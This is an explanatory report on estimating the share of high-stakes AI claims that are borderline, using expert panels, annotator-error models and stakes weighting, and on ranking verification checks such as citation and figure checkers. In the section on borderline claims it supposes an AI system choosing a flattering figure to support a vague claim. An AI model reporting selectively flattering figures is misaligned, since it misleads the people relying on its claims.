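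## How to estimate the share of high-stakes claims that are borderline

Nobody has measured what share of high-stakes AI claims are borderline. Existing datasets mix vagueness with other problems or filter out vague claims before counting, and the errors that courts catch are an unrepresentative sample. Researchers could measure the share with existing methods. They could take a few hundred claims that people act on, ask several qualified judges for a verdict on each, and then find out why the judges disagreed.

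### Choosing the claims

The study should cover claims that people rely on to make decisions, such as a dose that a nurse enters in a chart or a precedent that a lawyer cites in a brief. A hospital or law firm could find these claims by comparing AI answers with the documents its staff later wrote. Much AI text is never used this way, so a random sample of all claims would include many that affect nobody.

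Researchers would also have to keep vague claims in their sample. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) had experts check claims from AI answers about politics and current events, but discarded any claim that wasn't specific enough to verify. It also made 20% of its test claims false, although the worst of the four models it later assessed had a false-claim rate of only about 4%. These choices make sense for testing automated checkers, but they mean the test set can't be used to estimate how common any kind of claim is in actual use.

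A separate group should grade the stakes of each claim before anyone judges it, based on how much damage the claim would do if it were wrong and someone acted on it. People who did both jobs might rate a claim as important because they had just argued about it. The researchers would then sample each level of stakes separately, because if only a tenth of claims are high-stakes, a simple random sample of 600 would contain only about 60 of them.

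### Collecting the first verdicts

Two judges per claim are too few to identify borderline claims reliably. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases in which doctors decided whether an AI system's medical answer met a stated criterion. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. But 94% of cases had exactly two doctors, so most disagreements were one against one, and nobody could tell a stray mistake from an even division of opinion. Two judges also miss many borderline claims. If each judge is equally likely to call such a claim supported or refuted, two will agree by chance half the time, while five will all agree only one time in 16.

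Judges should be able to answer that a claim can't be settled. If five experts all say that no verdict is possible, they agree completely, so a measure of disagreement alone would not identify the claim as borderline. Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, propose a measure that treats explicit "can't solve" answers differently from a split between ordinary answers. Judges may also need a way to mark two verdicts as equally defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that when an item has several correct ratings, the way researchers ask for ratings affects their conclusions about the AI systems they are testing.

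Asking annotators how sure they are also helps. In *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of claims drawn from AI output, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.68 when no annotator reported doubt and 0.38 when at least one did. On review, some of the disagreements were mistakes, and others were reasonable differences in how people read the claim or the evidence.

### Re-examining the disagreements

The judges should review the disputed claims again in stages, each of which removes one cause of disagreement. The table uses invented numbers to show how this might work for 200 high-stakes claims.

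| Stage | What the judges receive | Claims resolved | Claims left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | The claim, the question and the full answer | 156 | 44 (22%) |
| Supply missing evidence | Every source that any judge found | 14 | 30 |
| Correct mistakes | One another's reasons, without names | 10 | 20 |
| Fix the reading | The possible readings, and any sign of which one the writer meant | 5 | 15 |
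| Fill in dates and comparisons | Details recovered from the context | 7 | 8 (4%) |

The eight claims left at the end are the estimate of how many claims are borderline, and the 44 disputed after the first round are a rough upper bound.

Giving judges the same evidence can greatly increase their agreement. In a small test by Niwa and colleagues, two new annotators relabelled 50 claims using the passage that the original annotators had relied on, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of the claims. If no evidence exists for a claim, the judges should record that and remove the claim from the count, because its wording didn't prevent the check.

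*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) has the best-developed method for finding mistakes. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They gave a reason for every label. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether every reason, including their own, made sense, without being shown who wrote it.

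| Labels kept | Agreement (alpha) | Different labels per pair |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those whose own author still accepted the reason | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those whose reason at least two of the other three accepted | 0.69 | 1.28 |

The annotators no longer stood by 221 of their 1,933 reasons (11%). Mistakes therefore caused some of the original disagreement, but some of it remained even under the strictest test. Earlier annotators had disagreed about these sentence pairs, so the figures would be different for ordinary claims. For estimating vagueness, it seems safer to drop only the labels that annotators themselves withdraw, because a majority vote can remove a reasonable reading as easily as a mistaken one.

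Later researchers have adapted this approach. *EVADE* (2025) tests whether language models can both write and validate the reasons, which would be cheaper but might let a model approve its own mistakes. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), annotators worked in two rounds, then said whether the boundary between neighbouring categories had felt blurred or they had confused categories that were far apart. Blurred boundaries are closer to what a study of borderline claims would measure.

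In the last two stages, judges may take a missing date or comparison from the question, the rest of the answer or the time of writing, but they may not choose whichever detail makes the claim true. If the context doesn't show which reading the writer meant, judges should give a verdict on each one. They should then exclude the claim from the count as ambiguous, unless one of its likely readings is borderline.

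There is some evidence that filling gaps would help. In HealthBench, other doctors had recorded what kind of uncertainty each question involved:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases on which doctors disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

The doctors disagreed about twice as often when the question lacked context that the writer could have supplied. They disagreed no more than usual when medicine had no clear answer, perhaps because they agreed that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. But the three categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't test whether the doctors would agree once the missing context was added.

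*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) added context in an experiment on rating offensive comments and the similarity of words. Extra context reduced ambiguity by 21% to 26% among the 10% of items that individual raters had found most ambiguous. Guidelines written after a group discussion reduced disagreement by 11% to 22% among the 10% of items with the most disagreement. But giving context for every item raised average disagreement by 2% to 4%. This is a good reason to match the remedy to the problem instead of giving judges every remedy at once.

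Judges who discuss what counts as "well tolerated" for long enough may simply agree on a cutoff, so they should exchange reasons but not negotiate new thresholds. Some disagreements will remain after discussion. *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019), a University of Waterloo study in which 36 experts adjudicated 4,543 disputed classifications of sleep stages, examined why some of the disputes persisted.

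### When agreement or disagreement misleads

First-round disagreement usually overstates vagueness by a wide margin. Suppose five judges label claims that are all clear, and each judge independently mislabels 5% of them. The chance that all five are right about a given claim is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so they will disagree on about 23% of the claims.

First-round disagreement can also underestimate the share of borderline claims, because judges may share a convention that hides them. Wilde and colleagues told their experts to mark a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and otherwise "true", even if it was ambiguous. Experts who followed this rule perfectly would all have marked every borderline claim "true". But alpha was only 0.39, and Wilde and colleagues found that most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. One disputed claim was that "most states"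 openly say the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit.

Agreement was much higher (0.72) when experts judged whether an answer was politically neutral, although "neutral" is at least as vague as "most". The experts followed a detailed flowchart, and Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that no set of rules fully settles what "neutral" means. A shared procedure can therefore produce agreement about a vague word without making the word less vague.

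Judges can also share a blind spot. Language models are cheap enough to label thousands of claims, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers do the same kind of sentence-pair task and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. He estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

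Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With *k* = 9 and *φ* = 0.391, *n* is about 2.2. Adding more such models could never make the panel equivalent to more than 1/*φ*, or about 2.6, independent judges. When all nine models agreed, they matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time. Some mismatches may have been reasonable minority readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that its main panel of ten models was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

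Human experts with the same training can share blind spots too, so researchers should re-examine some of the claims on which everyone agreed. This can require a large sample. Suppose new judges check 50 of the 156 unanimous claims in the example and find none borderline. The share among all unanimous claims could still be as high as 6%, or about nine claims, which is more than the eight borderline claims already found. If the new judges checked all 156 and found none, they could be much more confident that few were hidden.

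The final 4% can be too high as well, if better-qualified judges could settle some of the eight remaining claims.

### Models of judge error

Statistical models can help to separate unreliable judges from difficult claims. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard one for patient records, where several observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. A program starts with a guess at the right verdict for every claim, usually the majority vote. It uses those guesses to estimate how often each judge makes each kind of error, and then revises the guesses by giving more weight to judges who seem reliable. It repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains, the probability that a claim's true verdict is *k* is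 proportional to

*π_k* × *θ*₁(*k*) × *θ*₂(*k*) × … × *θ_M*(*k*)

where *π_k* is the share of all claims with that verdict, and *θ_m*(*k*) is the chance that judge *m* would give the label they gave if *k* were correct.

Suppose half of all claims are true. Ann calls 5% of true claims and 90% of false claims "refuted". Bob and Carl are lenient, and each calls 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones "supported". If Ann says "refuted" and the other two say "supported", the odds that the claim is true are (0.05 / 0.90) × (0.95 / 0.60)², or about 0.14 to 1. Under this model, the claim has a 12% chance of being true, although the majority voted "supported". *STABLEVAL* (2026) uses the same kind of model to allow for strict and lenient judges when evaluating AI systems.

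The model assumes that, for a given true verdict, judges err independently of one another. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption. Judges who share a blind spot violate it. In Kohli's tests, Dawid and Skene's model and a simpler weighting method recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel had lost through shared errors.

An extension called GLAD adds the difficulty of each item. The chance that judge *m* labels item *i* correctly is

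1 / (1 + exp(−*α_m β_i*))

where *α_m* is the judge's ability and *β_i* is higher for easier items. If *β_i* is close to zero, even an excellent judge is right only about half the time. But this happens with clear claims too, if the evidence is hard to find. The model can identify claims that deserve another look, but it can't show why they are difficult.

Both models assume that every claim has a correct verdict. *AGORA* (2026) shows that when the quality being judged varies continuously, Dawid and Skene's model converges on the closest approximation that uses separate classes, and more data won't correct the mismatch. How well patients tolerate a drug varies continuously, so claims that a drug is "well tolerated" can have this problem.

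One solution is to add a class for items that have no right answer. *Unequal Voices* (2025) does this for texts that contain no clue to the speaker's identity. It assumes that annotators guess at random on these texts, and estimates from the labels how common they are. A model of borderline claims could work in the same way. With five judges who each make mistakes on 5% of clear claims and guess on borderline ones, the votes would divide as follows:

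| Vote | Clear claims | Borderline claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 77% | 6% |
| 4–1 | 20% | 31% |
| 3–2 | 2% | 63% |

Many 3–2 votes would therefore suggest many borderline claims. But if only 4% of 200 claims are borderline, we would expect about five 3–2 votes from borderline claims and four from clear ones, so somebody still has to read those claims to tell which are borderline. Real judges also don't guess at random on borderline claims. One doctor may always require a very low dropout rate before calling a drug "well tolerated", and a model that counts every departure from the consensus as an error will count her legitimate view as one.

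Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate such views from errors. In their model, a label depends on the meaning people share, the judge's own interpretation, the item's difficulty, the judge's general habits, and passing lapses such as tiredness. A judge without medical training might reject a true claim about vitamin D every time she sees it, while a tired judge might get a question about Venus wrong once. When Chew and colleagues applied the model to the VariErr data, they found that every factor played a part. Some pairs of annotators also consistently accepted each other's reasons more than others did. These pairs may have shared an interpretation, but the researchers note that they might only have shared a shortcut or learned from the same guidelines. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) also found stable differences between the annotators,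 but there were only four of them, so the results are weak evidence about judges in general.

Researchers have to show some claims to the same judge twice to tell a lapse from a settled interpretation. HealthBench has no such repeats. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with abnormal but non-cancerous cells and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

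### Weighting the results by stakes

The estimates for each level of stakes can be combined in two ways. Suppose an organisation acts on 10,000 AI claims a year, and researchers take a sample of 200 from each level:

| Stakes | Claims | Unsettled in the sample | Estimated borderline claims | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6,000 | 30 of 200 (15%) | 900 | 1 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 16 of 200 (8%) | 240 | 10 |
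| High | 1,000 | 8 of 200 (4%) | 40 | 100 |

The claim share is (900 + 240 + 40) / 10,000, or 11.8%. To weight it by stakes, multiply each count by its weight:

(900 × 1 + 240 × 10 + 40 × 100) / (6,000 × 1 + 3,000 × 10 + 1,000 × 100) = 7,300 / 136,000 = 5.4%

The high-stakes figure affects the weighted share most. If it were 30% instead of 4%, the claim share would rise only to 14.4%, but the weighted share would be 24.5%. Using weights of 1, 3 and 10 would change the original weighted share to 8.1%, so researchers should choose the weights before they see the results.

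The high-stakes share also rests on only eight borderline claims out of 200, so its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 8%. Across that range, the weighted share goes from about 4% to 8%. The researchers could estimate the weighted share more precisely, without labelling more claims, by taking about 390 of the 600 from the high-stakes group. No sample size would correct for judges who share a convention or a blind spot, because the interval covers only sampling error.

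The weighted share equals the loss share only if borderline and clear claims are equally likely to be faulty, and if faults of both kinds do equal damage at the same level of stakes. If *w* is the weighted share and *r* is the expected harm from a borderline claim divided by that from a clear claim with the same stakes, then

loss share = *wr* / (*wr* + 1 − *w*)

| Expected harm of a borderline claim relative to a clear one (*r*) | Loss share when *w* = 5.4% |
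|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 5.4% |
| 4 | 18.5% |

It isn't obvious which row is most realistic. A borderline claim is at least close to the truth, whereas a wrong dose can be off by a factor of ten. But most of a system's borderline claims may mislead readers while nearly all its doses are right. Judges should therefore also record which claims would mislead a reader. The eight high-stakes borderline claims are too few to give a reliable rate, so studying the loss share would need a much larger sample than studying the claim share.

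### Whether stakes and vagueness rise together

In the example, borderline claims become rarer as the stakes rise, but they could plausibly become more common instead. Some of the most important decisions depend on vague words, such as whether a drug is "safe" for a patient or whether a company's loss is "material" enough to tell investors about. Rule-makers often choose broad words for important matters because they can't list every case in advance. People also tend to seek advice when the facts are close to a boundary.

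People have good reason to be precise when mistakes have serious consequences. Prescriptions give doses in milligrams, courts set filing deadlines by date, and the FDA discourages drug companies from writing "well-tolerated" on labels. A hospital's AI system may therefore make exact claims more often than a travel website's, but also make a few vague ones that matter a great deal.

The available evidence suggests at most a weak link between how high the stakes of a claim are and how likely it is to be borderline. In HealthBench, doctors disagreed on 25.8% of the cases about emergency referrals, where a bad answer could be fatal, compared with 22.5% overall. They disagreed most (30.0%) on whether an AI system had asked for enough context, which isn't obviously a higher-stakes question. The AI models in Lenz's study also disagreed more about health than about history. But these are all rates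 of disagreement, and vague words may not have caused the differences.

A fair test would compare high-stakes and low-stakes claims within the same field, since medicine and travel writing differ in many ways besides their stakes. It would also need larger samples. With 200 claims in each group, the gap between 4% for high stakes and 15% for low stakes is too large to attribute to chance, but a gap between 4% and 8% could be due to chance. Researchers would need about 550 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller gap.

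## Where checking effort should go

Even if an organisation knew how many of its AI-generated claims were borderline, it would still have to decide which to check first, because it would rarely have time to check them all. That decision depends on more than how clear a claim is, since a common error may do too little damage to be worth looking for, and a check for a serious error may take hours and still miss it.

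### Ranking checks by the loss they prevent

One way to compare checks is by how much expected loss each prevents per minute of work:

priority = *p* × *L* × *d* / *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong, *L* is the loss if the error goes uncorrected, *d* is the chance that the check finds an error if there is one, and *c* is the number of minutes the check takes.

Suppose an AI system writes a report on whether a company should buy one of its suppliers. All the numbers below are invented.

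| Check | *p* | *L* | *d* | *c* | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cited source exist? | 0.05 | 50 | 0.98 | 1 | 2.45 |
| Is the figure right? | 0.08 | 40 | 0.95 | 3 | 1.01 |
| Does the source support the claim? | 0.15 | 50 | 0.80 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Is the evaluative judgment sound? | 0.20 | 50 | 0.30 | 20 | 0.15 |

The judgment, for example that the supplier is "well managed", is more likely to be wrong than anything else in the table, but it ranks last because a 20-minute check would find only 30% of the errors. Vague wording affects the ranking mainly by making a check slower and less likely to find a fault.

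If the report has 20 citations and 10 figures, a checker with one hour could look up every citation, compare every figure with the supplier's accounts, and spend the last ten minutes reading one source. This would prevent about 85 units of expected loss, compared with 9 if she spent the hour checking three judgments.

The order changes if the whole purchase depends on the supplier being well managed. With a loss of 1,000 instead of 50, that judgment has a priority of 3.0 and moves to first place. It overtakes the citation check once the loss passes about 817. So a claim that is hard to settle can deserve more attention than any clear one.

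Losses also vary within each row. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) advises publishers who lack the resources to verify every citation to start with those that support central conclusions, quantitative findings and choices of method.

### Matching checks to legal mistakes

The Free Law Project, an American non-profit that publishes court records, has drawn up a practical guide of this kind for lawyers. Hicks matches four mistakes in AI-written legal work to whatever catches them:

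| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | Citation Lookup, the project's free search tool |
| A real case that doesn't support the point | A careful reading of the case |
| A case that a court has overturned or set aside | A citator, which tracks what later courts did with a case |
| Giving up a point or an argument that the client needed | A lawyer familiar with the dispute and the client's interests |

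Citation Lookup handles one citation at a time, but developers can use a related service to compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million on record. Checking each citation this way takes very little effort. Citators have existed for decades but require a paid subscription, so checking a citation with one costs a large firm much less than it costs someone representing himself. The project behind Citation Lookup is building a free citator.

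No software on the list catches a misstated case or a harmful concession. Hicks warns that Citation Lookup shows only that a case exists and where to read it.

The ranking also depends on whose loss counts. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed requiring a person to verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. As described there, the rule would not require anyone to look for needless concessions. Such concessions harm the client, who therefore has good reason to want that check even though a court has little reason to require it.

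### How well software finds bad citations

The invented report assumed that a one-minute check finds 98% of nonexistent sources. Some tools come close to that rate, but they also flag many real sources, and someone then has to look at each one.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They checked the references manually and judged 33 to be nonexistent or to have serious faults, such as the wrong authors. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, tested their own tool on 3,356 references from real manuscripts, of which 467 were bad.

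The last column below applies the ranking rule to these results. It assumes that 5% of references are bad, that each bad one causes a loss of 50 units if left uncorrected, that the software is free, and that a person needs five minutes to resolve each flag.

| Tool | Bad references caught | Real references flagged | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 0.91 |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 0.94 |
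| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | 1.05 |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% | 0.49 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 0.92 |
| CiteAudit | 95% | 5% | 4.92 |

With most of the free tools, false alarms lower the citation check's priority below the figure check's, which is 1.01. HalluCiteChecker misses almost half of the bad references, yet has about the same priority as RefChecker because it wastes less of people's time. The rule measures efficiency, so a lawyer who can't risk a single fake case in a brief should still prefer RefChecker. CiteAudit looks far better than the rest, but its developers tested it on different references.

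Results also depend on what share of the references are invalid. *GhostCite* (2026) hand-checked 400 citations that software had passed and 400 that it had rejected. The software was right about all 400 passed citations and 392 (98%) of the rejected ones. But about half of the citations in that study were invalid. If only 5% had been, the same software would have been right about roughly 73% of its rejections.

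Performance on artificial errors can be misleading too. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 flagged none of 3,586 real references in a test set with computer-generated fakes. It flagged 1,379 of 2,889 in the set from real manuscripts, where the references were messier.

Software that checks references usually compares them with a database of publications, and the authors' names tend to be the best clue. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran 100 known fakes through a checker that scores how closely each reference matches a real paper. The checker confidently identified only 66 as fake, called 28 "partial" matches and passed six as genuine. Many of the fakes had titles close to those of real papers, but their author lists seldom matched. The test included no real references, so it couldn't show how often the checker mistakes real references for fakes.

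*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) recommends that a person check citations that fail to match a database record, rather than having software reject them automatically. Databases have gaps and references come in odd formats, so real citations can fail to match. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), 8 of 75 citations that software had classed as hallucinated turned out to be real. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) shows that human attention is most useful for citations that software labels "unresolved". Its software was right about only 43% of these, compared with about 97% of those it labelled "existing" and 88% of those it labelled "fabricated".

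### Why a correct-looking figure needs its source

A program can check whether a number such as "0.045" appears in a file, but not, by that search alone, whether a paper describes the number correctly. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced numbers in research papers by AI agents back to the files from the agents' experiments. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the files but referred to something else. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another took a multiplier of 1.57 from a line recording that a step had lasted 1.57 seconds.

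A program that only looks for the number would accept 87% to 95% of these errors, so its chance of finding one is around 10%, far below the 95% in the invented report. It may still be worth running because it takes almost no effort, but a number that passes is hardly more likely to be correct than before.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the files. It certified only about a quarter of the numbers, and 92% of those certifications were right. Most of the numbers it didn't certify were also correct, so treating them as false would have been a serious mistake.

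A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, also checked the numbers against the evidence. It accepted 95% of the properly supported numbers, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones (36%). Of the 52 numbers that both the model and the strict program accepted, 51 were supported. A checker could reasonably pass the numbers that both accept and look at the rest herself.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) proposes checking figures mechanically against the data they came from. In its example, a model puts growth in the Philippines at 6% when the World Bank's figure is 5.7%. The comparison is easy once the answer includes the dataset, country and year, which is another reason to ask AI systems for complete claims.

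### What it costs to check a source's support

Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder, and errors are common even without AI. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) cites an earlier manual audit of scholarly citations that put the rate of major errors at 11.9% and the rate of all errors at 25.4%. The invented report's 15% falls between those rates.

Software can do this check very cheaply. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a model that returns only a verdict and a probability. On the same 495 claims, their accuracy was about 73% and 74%, with supported and unsupported claims weighted equally. Jev cost 5 cents per 1,000 claims, compared with $8.93 for Astra.

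Jev passed 23% of the unsupported claims and Astra passed 14%. If 150 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, Astra catches about 14 more of them for an extra $8.88, or roughly 65 cents per additional error caught. Astra's price is 187 times Jev's, but 65 cents is very little compared with ten minutes of a professional's time.

Using a more expensive model doesn't guarantee a better check, however. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on whether web pages supported the claims that cited them. The models' agreement with the human-reviewed answers (kappa) ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, and the differences between models were small enough to be due to chance. A working link is also weak evidence that a page supports a claim. In this test, 98.4% of the links worked, but only 18.4% of the citations supported their claims, a low share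 because the researchers had planted many errors.

He and colleagues estimate that checking a citation costs about 1.2 cents with a system that searches a whole paper for relevant passages. They recommend it for screening, with experts reviewing the citations it flags. Their best fully automatic version scored 0.69 out of 1 on a measure that averages performance on accurate citations, minor errors and major errors.

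### Starting cheap and escalating

Evans and colleagues suggest organising checks in tiers. Anyone could run cheap public software on a mildly suspicious statement. If the result were uncertain or someone were willing to pay, the statement would move up to a more careful check, and eventually to an exhaustive investigation. Because few statements would get that far, each investigation could use a panel of experts, or a jury of ordinary people with time to study the question. The cheaper tiers would be designed to predict the top tier's decision, so people who trusted the top tier would have some reason to trust the others.

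The invented report shows how much time a first tier can save. Hobbs and Hinson tested two inexpensive models that each caught about 67% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected about 11% of supported ones. Suppose one of these models screens 100 claims, 15 of them unsupported, and a person then spends ten minutes on each claim it rejects. As before, she recognises 80% of the errors she sees.

| Step | Minutes | Errors found | Priority |
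|---|---|---|---|
| Read the source for every claim | 1,000 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Read only for the claims the model rejects | 194 | 8 | 2.07 |
| Then read for all the others | 806 | 4 | 0.25 |

Screening finds two thirds of the errors in a fifth of the time. Reading the sources for the remaining claims is then much less worthwhile, because only about 6% of those claims are wrong. But if one of those errors could bankrupt the buyer, the checker should keep reading.

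Hobbs and Hinson's own system runs every claim through two cheap models, then through a more expensive one unless both are confident that the source supports the claim. The cheap pair settled 20% of 29,320 claims and was right about 98.7% of those. The expensive model still had to check the other 80%, so the savings were modest. CiteAudit likewise checks its record of verified references first, then searches the web, and runs a slower search of scholarly sources only if the reference is still in doubt.

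Checking a few claims from a long text is not a substitute for screening all of them. If 5 of 100 claims are wrong and someone checks 10 at random, she has a 58% chance of finding no errors. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) recommends increasing the number of checks as the number of claims grows, or limiting the length of the text. Depending on the result of the checks, the publisher could release the text, order more checks or a fuller review, or withhold it.

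### What to do with a borderline claim

Moving a borderline claim up a tier in search of a verdict wastes time. A checker has several better options.

It is usually best to ask for the figure behind the claim. "Belvarone was well tolerated" can become "9% of patients stopped taking belvarone because of side effects, against 4% on a dummy pill", which someone can check against the trial report in a few minutes. In the invented report, the same change would turn a judgment with a priority of 0.15 into a figure with a priority of about 1. Asking for figures also removes any advantage a system gains from vaguer wording. However, the system may choose a flattering figure, such as the number who stopped treatment when many others had severe side effects but carried on. The checker should therefore decide which figures she needs before she asks.

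If readers would apply different standards to the same figures, the text can give the range of readings. For example, a cancer specialist would consider 9% low, but someone with slightly raised blood pressure might not. For the minimum-wage question, Evans and colleagues suggest reporting every survey of economists' views. They recognise that constant caveats would irritate people, and expect this to discourage developers from overusing them.

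If someone has to act on a vague claim, a qualified person should handle it. A doctor may be able to say clearly whether the patient in front of her could put up with belvarone's likely side effects, even though she can't discover whether the drug is "really" well tolerated. Her answer is a decision about one patient, so nobody should record it as proof of the general claim. Software can help by separating out such claims. In ordinary use, Hobbs and Hinson's system lists opinions and forecasts in its report without scoring them.

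The remaining option is to leave the claim out, which is sensible when nothing depends on it. A hotel description loses little without the word "spacious". Deleting "well tolerated" is riskier if it is the only mention of side effects, because readers may assume there were none.

### Whether cheap checks crowd out serious errors

Critics could object that this ranking favours errors that are easy to find. A manager's report that her team removed 40 fake citations this month would leave out any disastrous misreading that nobody looked for.

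The rule gives weight to rare disasters only if someone estimates them correctly. Suppose an error has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring and would cause a loss of 100,000 units, and a 20-minute check would find it 30% of the time. The check has a priority of 1.5, so it ranks above the figures. If the manager guesses a loss of 10,000 instead, the priority drops to 0.15 and the check may never happen. People have little experience of rare disasters, so a tenfold mistake is quite possible.

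A sensible precaution is to set aside time for the most consequential claims before ranking the others. In the invented report, the checker could reserve 20 minutes of her hour for checking the judgment on management. She would give up checking one source and about three figures, which together are worth 16 units. If the judgment matters no more than the other claims, she gains 3 units from checking it, a net loss of 13. If the purchase depends on it, she gains 60, a net gain of 44.

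Checks that take little effort can also help find serious errors. A fake citation suggests that nobody read the draft carefully, so a checker who finds one should raise her estimate of *p* for everything else in it.

### Whether a system will skip the claims that need a person

Tiered checking works only if the first tier passes hard claims to a higher one. If it mistakes a hard claim for a clear one, it will settle the claim without further review. Models that sorted a credit agent's rules often made a similar mistake, classifying rules that required judgment as simple lookups.

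A model's own confidence may be a poor guide to which claims need more checking. In a study by do Rosario and Atef, Jev settled the claims it was confident about and the others went to Astra. This saved money, but sending a similar number of claims to Astra at random worked just as well. The combination also passed 19% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14% for Astra alone.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a related problem with maths questions whose correct answers were known. A cheap verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a very small model but 55% of those from a larger one, whose mistakes were more convincing. A stronger verifier accepted only about 5% of wrong answers on a harder set of questions, but it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which used up much of the saving. Because the system counted only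 the errors its verifier detected, its measured error rate stayed at about 3% throughout one series of runs, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

Agreement between different checkers seems to be a better signal than one model's confidence, judging by Hobbs and Hinson's 98.7% and the 51 of 52 numbers in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' test. But neither result shows that software can recognise a borderline claim. Hobbs and Hinson's test set labels every claim either supported or not supported, so a system could do well on it without learning that some claims are neither.

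The objection is strong enough that no system should decide by itself which claims a person sees. An organisation can list the kinds of claim that a person should always check, such as drug doses and advice to settle a lawsuit, even if the software classifies them as clear. It can also have people review a random sample of the claims that the software settled, without seeing its verdicts. If they review 100 and find none that needed judgment, the true share of settled claims that need it is probably below 3%. At $7.50 per claim, which is what the Japanese annotators cost, reviewing 100 would cost $750.

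Random samples are much worse at finding rare, grave errors. If 5 of 10,000 settled claims contain such an error, a sample of 100 will miss all five about 95% of the time. When the stakes are high, the list of claims that always go to a person therefore matters more than the sample.
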